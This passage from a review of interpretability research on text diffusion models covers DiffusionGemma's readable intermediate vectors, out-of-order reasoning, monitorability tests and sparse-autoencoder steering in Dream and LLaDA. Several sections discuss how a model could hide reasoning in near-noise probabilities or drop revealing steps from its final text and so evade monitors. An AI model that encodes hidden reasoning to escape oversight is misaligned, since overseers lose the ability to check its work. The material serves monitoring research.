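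With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of tokens were explained even in the first steps. Most were guesses at the words that would appear at that position or nearby. The top 8 included many unexplained tokens, especially in late steps, when the model gives one token nearly all the probability and the other seven are mostly noise. Engels and colleagues could not rule out that some of these tokens carry hidden reasoning, although the 3% test suggests the model rarely depends on them.

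The definition of an explained token is fairly generous, since it covers up to about 1,000 tokens for each position. That is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, but common words and punctuation marks appear near almost any position, so some will match by chance.

Engels and colleagues removed information from the vectors but didn't insert a chosen token to see whether the generated text changed to match. Their test shows which information the model can do without, but not how precisely someone could steer the model by editing the vectors.

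### Why the vectors are readable

The self-conditioning vector is readable largely because it is a weighted sum of token embeddings, and the weights are the model's predictions, which anyone running the model can record. Training also pushes those predictions towards the correct final text. By contrast, COCONUT, an experimental method for reasoning without words, feeds a model's last hidden state back into its first layer, and that state need not correspond to a mixture of words.

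A vector can be a weighted sum and still be unreadable. With 262,000 weights per position, a model could in principle encode information in many tiny probabilities that look like noise. The experiment with the leading tokens is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't depend on such a code. Engels and colleagues warn that a model might depend on one if it had a different design, or if it had much more reinforcement learning based only on whether its answers were right. Such training rewards any use of the vectors that helps the model answer correctly, including uses that no longer resemble guesses at words.

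Readable information is also available only between denoising steps. The logit lens converts a layer's activations into token scores, but Engels and colleagues had trouble getting it to work well on the layers within each step. They suggest trying versions of the lens with a trained conversion for each layer.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) classifies DiffusionGemma as having high opaque depth despite these results. Its measure counts a value as readable only if the model learned to produce it as text, or as another kind of data people can understand, and still uses it that way. A mixture of embeddings fails this test. LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens between steps, so they count as shallow.

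The two groups are partly answering different questions. Sheffield and colleagues want a measure that developers can apply before training a model, when nobody can yet test what its vectors contain, while Engels and colleagues examined one finished model. They also disagree about the future. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that interpreting vectors can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect interpretation to work less well as models grow.

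### How a text takes shape

Even if people can read every intermediate guess, they may not understand how the model gets from one to the next. Engels and colleagues call understanding the guesses variable transparency and understanding the steps between them algorithmic transparency. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites their work as evidence that DiffusionGemma preserves algorithmic transparency, but Engels and colleagues are more cautious and describe their case studies as a first step.

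Several of the cases involve reasoning out of order. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, DiffusionGemma predicted after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be empty, while it was still uncertain about most of the words. The final answer had 50 tokens. When it wrote a Python function, it settled the main loop before the variables and comments that come earlier in the code.

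In another case, the prompt asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and requested the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 the leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps the model filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 doesn't count. An ordinary model would have had to commit to an answer before writing any of the reasoning. DiffusionGemma doesn't always correct itself, and sometimes an early answer becomes fixed before the reasoning is complete.

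*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured the order more systematically by recording when the sampler first accepted each token in 600 generated texts. A rank correlation of 1 between a token's position and the step at which the sampler accepted it would mean that the order was strictly left to right. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.60 for prose, code, mathematics and factual answers. For JSON, a format for structured data, it was −0.04, so JSON had practically no left-to-right order. The sampler also reopened accepted positions an average of 7.5 times per text.

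Engels and colleagues use "smearing" for predictions that spread over several possibilities. In token smearing, the model gives one word some probability at many neighbouring positions, as if the word were certain to appear but its position were still undecided. For example, when the model wrote a function to check brackets, it spread probability for "bracket" across much of the description before the word settled into its final positions.

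In sequence smearing, the model's predictions mix different versions of a whole stretch of text. At step 3 of the square-number problem, they were a roughly equal mixture of a version with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. In the second version, every word after the answer was one position further right. This could make the model harder to monitor, because a list of likely tokens at each position doesn't show which tokens belong together. Engels and colleagues found sequence smearing only for differences in spacing, not for two lines of reasoning with different meanings.

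In the last case, the final text left out a digit the model had used. The prompt asked for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, DiffusionGemma first produced the 3, worked out the later numbers, and then replaced the digit with "Gold". Engels and colleagues call this intermediate-context reasoning. Readers can tell from the prompt what "Gold" stands for, so nothing important is hidden here, but the same process could remove a more revealing step. These cases are all individual examples, and Engels and colleagues don't know how common the behaviours are.

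### Monitoring the finished text

Engels and colleagues used published monitorability tests to find out whether such behaviour makes the model harder to supervise. In these tests, another model reads the reasoning and the answer and must work out what influenced them. For instance, it may have to detect that a hint in the prompt changed the answer, or identify which theorem the solution relied on. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were similarly easy to monitor, even though the monitor received only the finished text.

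DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test, and shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor, so the comparison probably wasn't biased in its favour. But the results cover only about half of the 12 available datasets. On five of the others, at least one model hardly responded to the change in the prompt, and on the sixth DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was nothing to detect.

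The responses also spanned many canvases. DiffusionGemma can't revise a finished canvas, so from one canvas to the next it reasons from left to right like an ordinary language model. The tests therefore provide little evidence about reasoning within one canvas, where the unusual behaviour occurs. This gap would matter more for a model with a larger canvas, which could solve a difficult problem before finalising any of its text.

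### DLM-Scope: sparse autoencoders for text diffusion

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B to study the models' internal representations and try to control their output. The autoencoders had about 16,000 features at each of six layers.

In a masked diffusion model, some positions in the input contain words and others contain a mask symbol. The activation at a masked position has to represent a missing word that the model infers from the context, while the activation at an unmasked position represents a word that is already there. Wang and colleagues masked a random share of each training text and trained one set of autoencoders on the masked positions and another on the unmasked ones.

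Replacing a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction normally makes a language model's predictions worse. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, it sometimes improved them slightly, especially when few features were active. Perhaps the reconstruction leaves out noise.

To steer the text, they add a feature's direction f to the residual stream at every denoising step k:

X' = X + a · m · cₖ · fᵀ

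X has one row for each position, a is the steering strength, and m adjusts it to the scale of the feature. The column cₖ contains a 1 for each position to steer and a 0 for the others. In Dream, the edit is applied to all positions, and in LLaDA only to those still masked. Unlike DiffusionGemma, neither model passes vectors between steps, so the edit can affect the next step only through the tokens it has changed. Adding the direction at every step maintains its influence. When a feature for audio equipment was used for steering, a story that began "Once upon a time" went on to describe sound coming from two speakers.

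Wang and colleagues compared Dream with Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model of the same size. The score is the increase in the target concept plus 0.3 times the relative improvement in fluency, which is negative if the text becomes less fluent.

| Layer | Qwen | Dream, unmasked positions | Dream, masked positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
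| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The columns for Dream refer to the positions used to train the autoencoder. Steering worked better in Dream than in Qwen at every layer except 14. At that layer, Qwen and the better Dream autoencoder increased the concept equally (0.22), but Qwen's text stayed more fluent. Dream's largest advantage was at layer 27, where steering had almost no effect on Qwen.

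The comparison doesn't establish that diffusion models have better features. Much of the difference could come from repetition, because Dream received the edit at all positions in each of 30 denoising steps, while Qwen received it in a single left-to-right pass. The texts were also only 30 tokens long, and the experiment didn't include prompting, which outperformed sparse autoencoder features by a wide margin in AxBench.

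Wang and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream still worked on the instruction-tuned version, which would avoid the need to train new ones. The original autoencoders reconstructed the tuned model's activations almost as well as new ones did at every layer except 27, where steering had been most effective.
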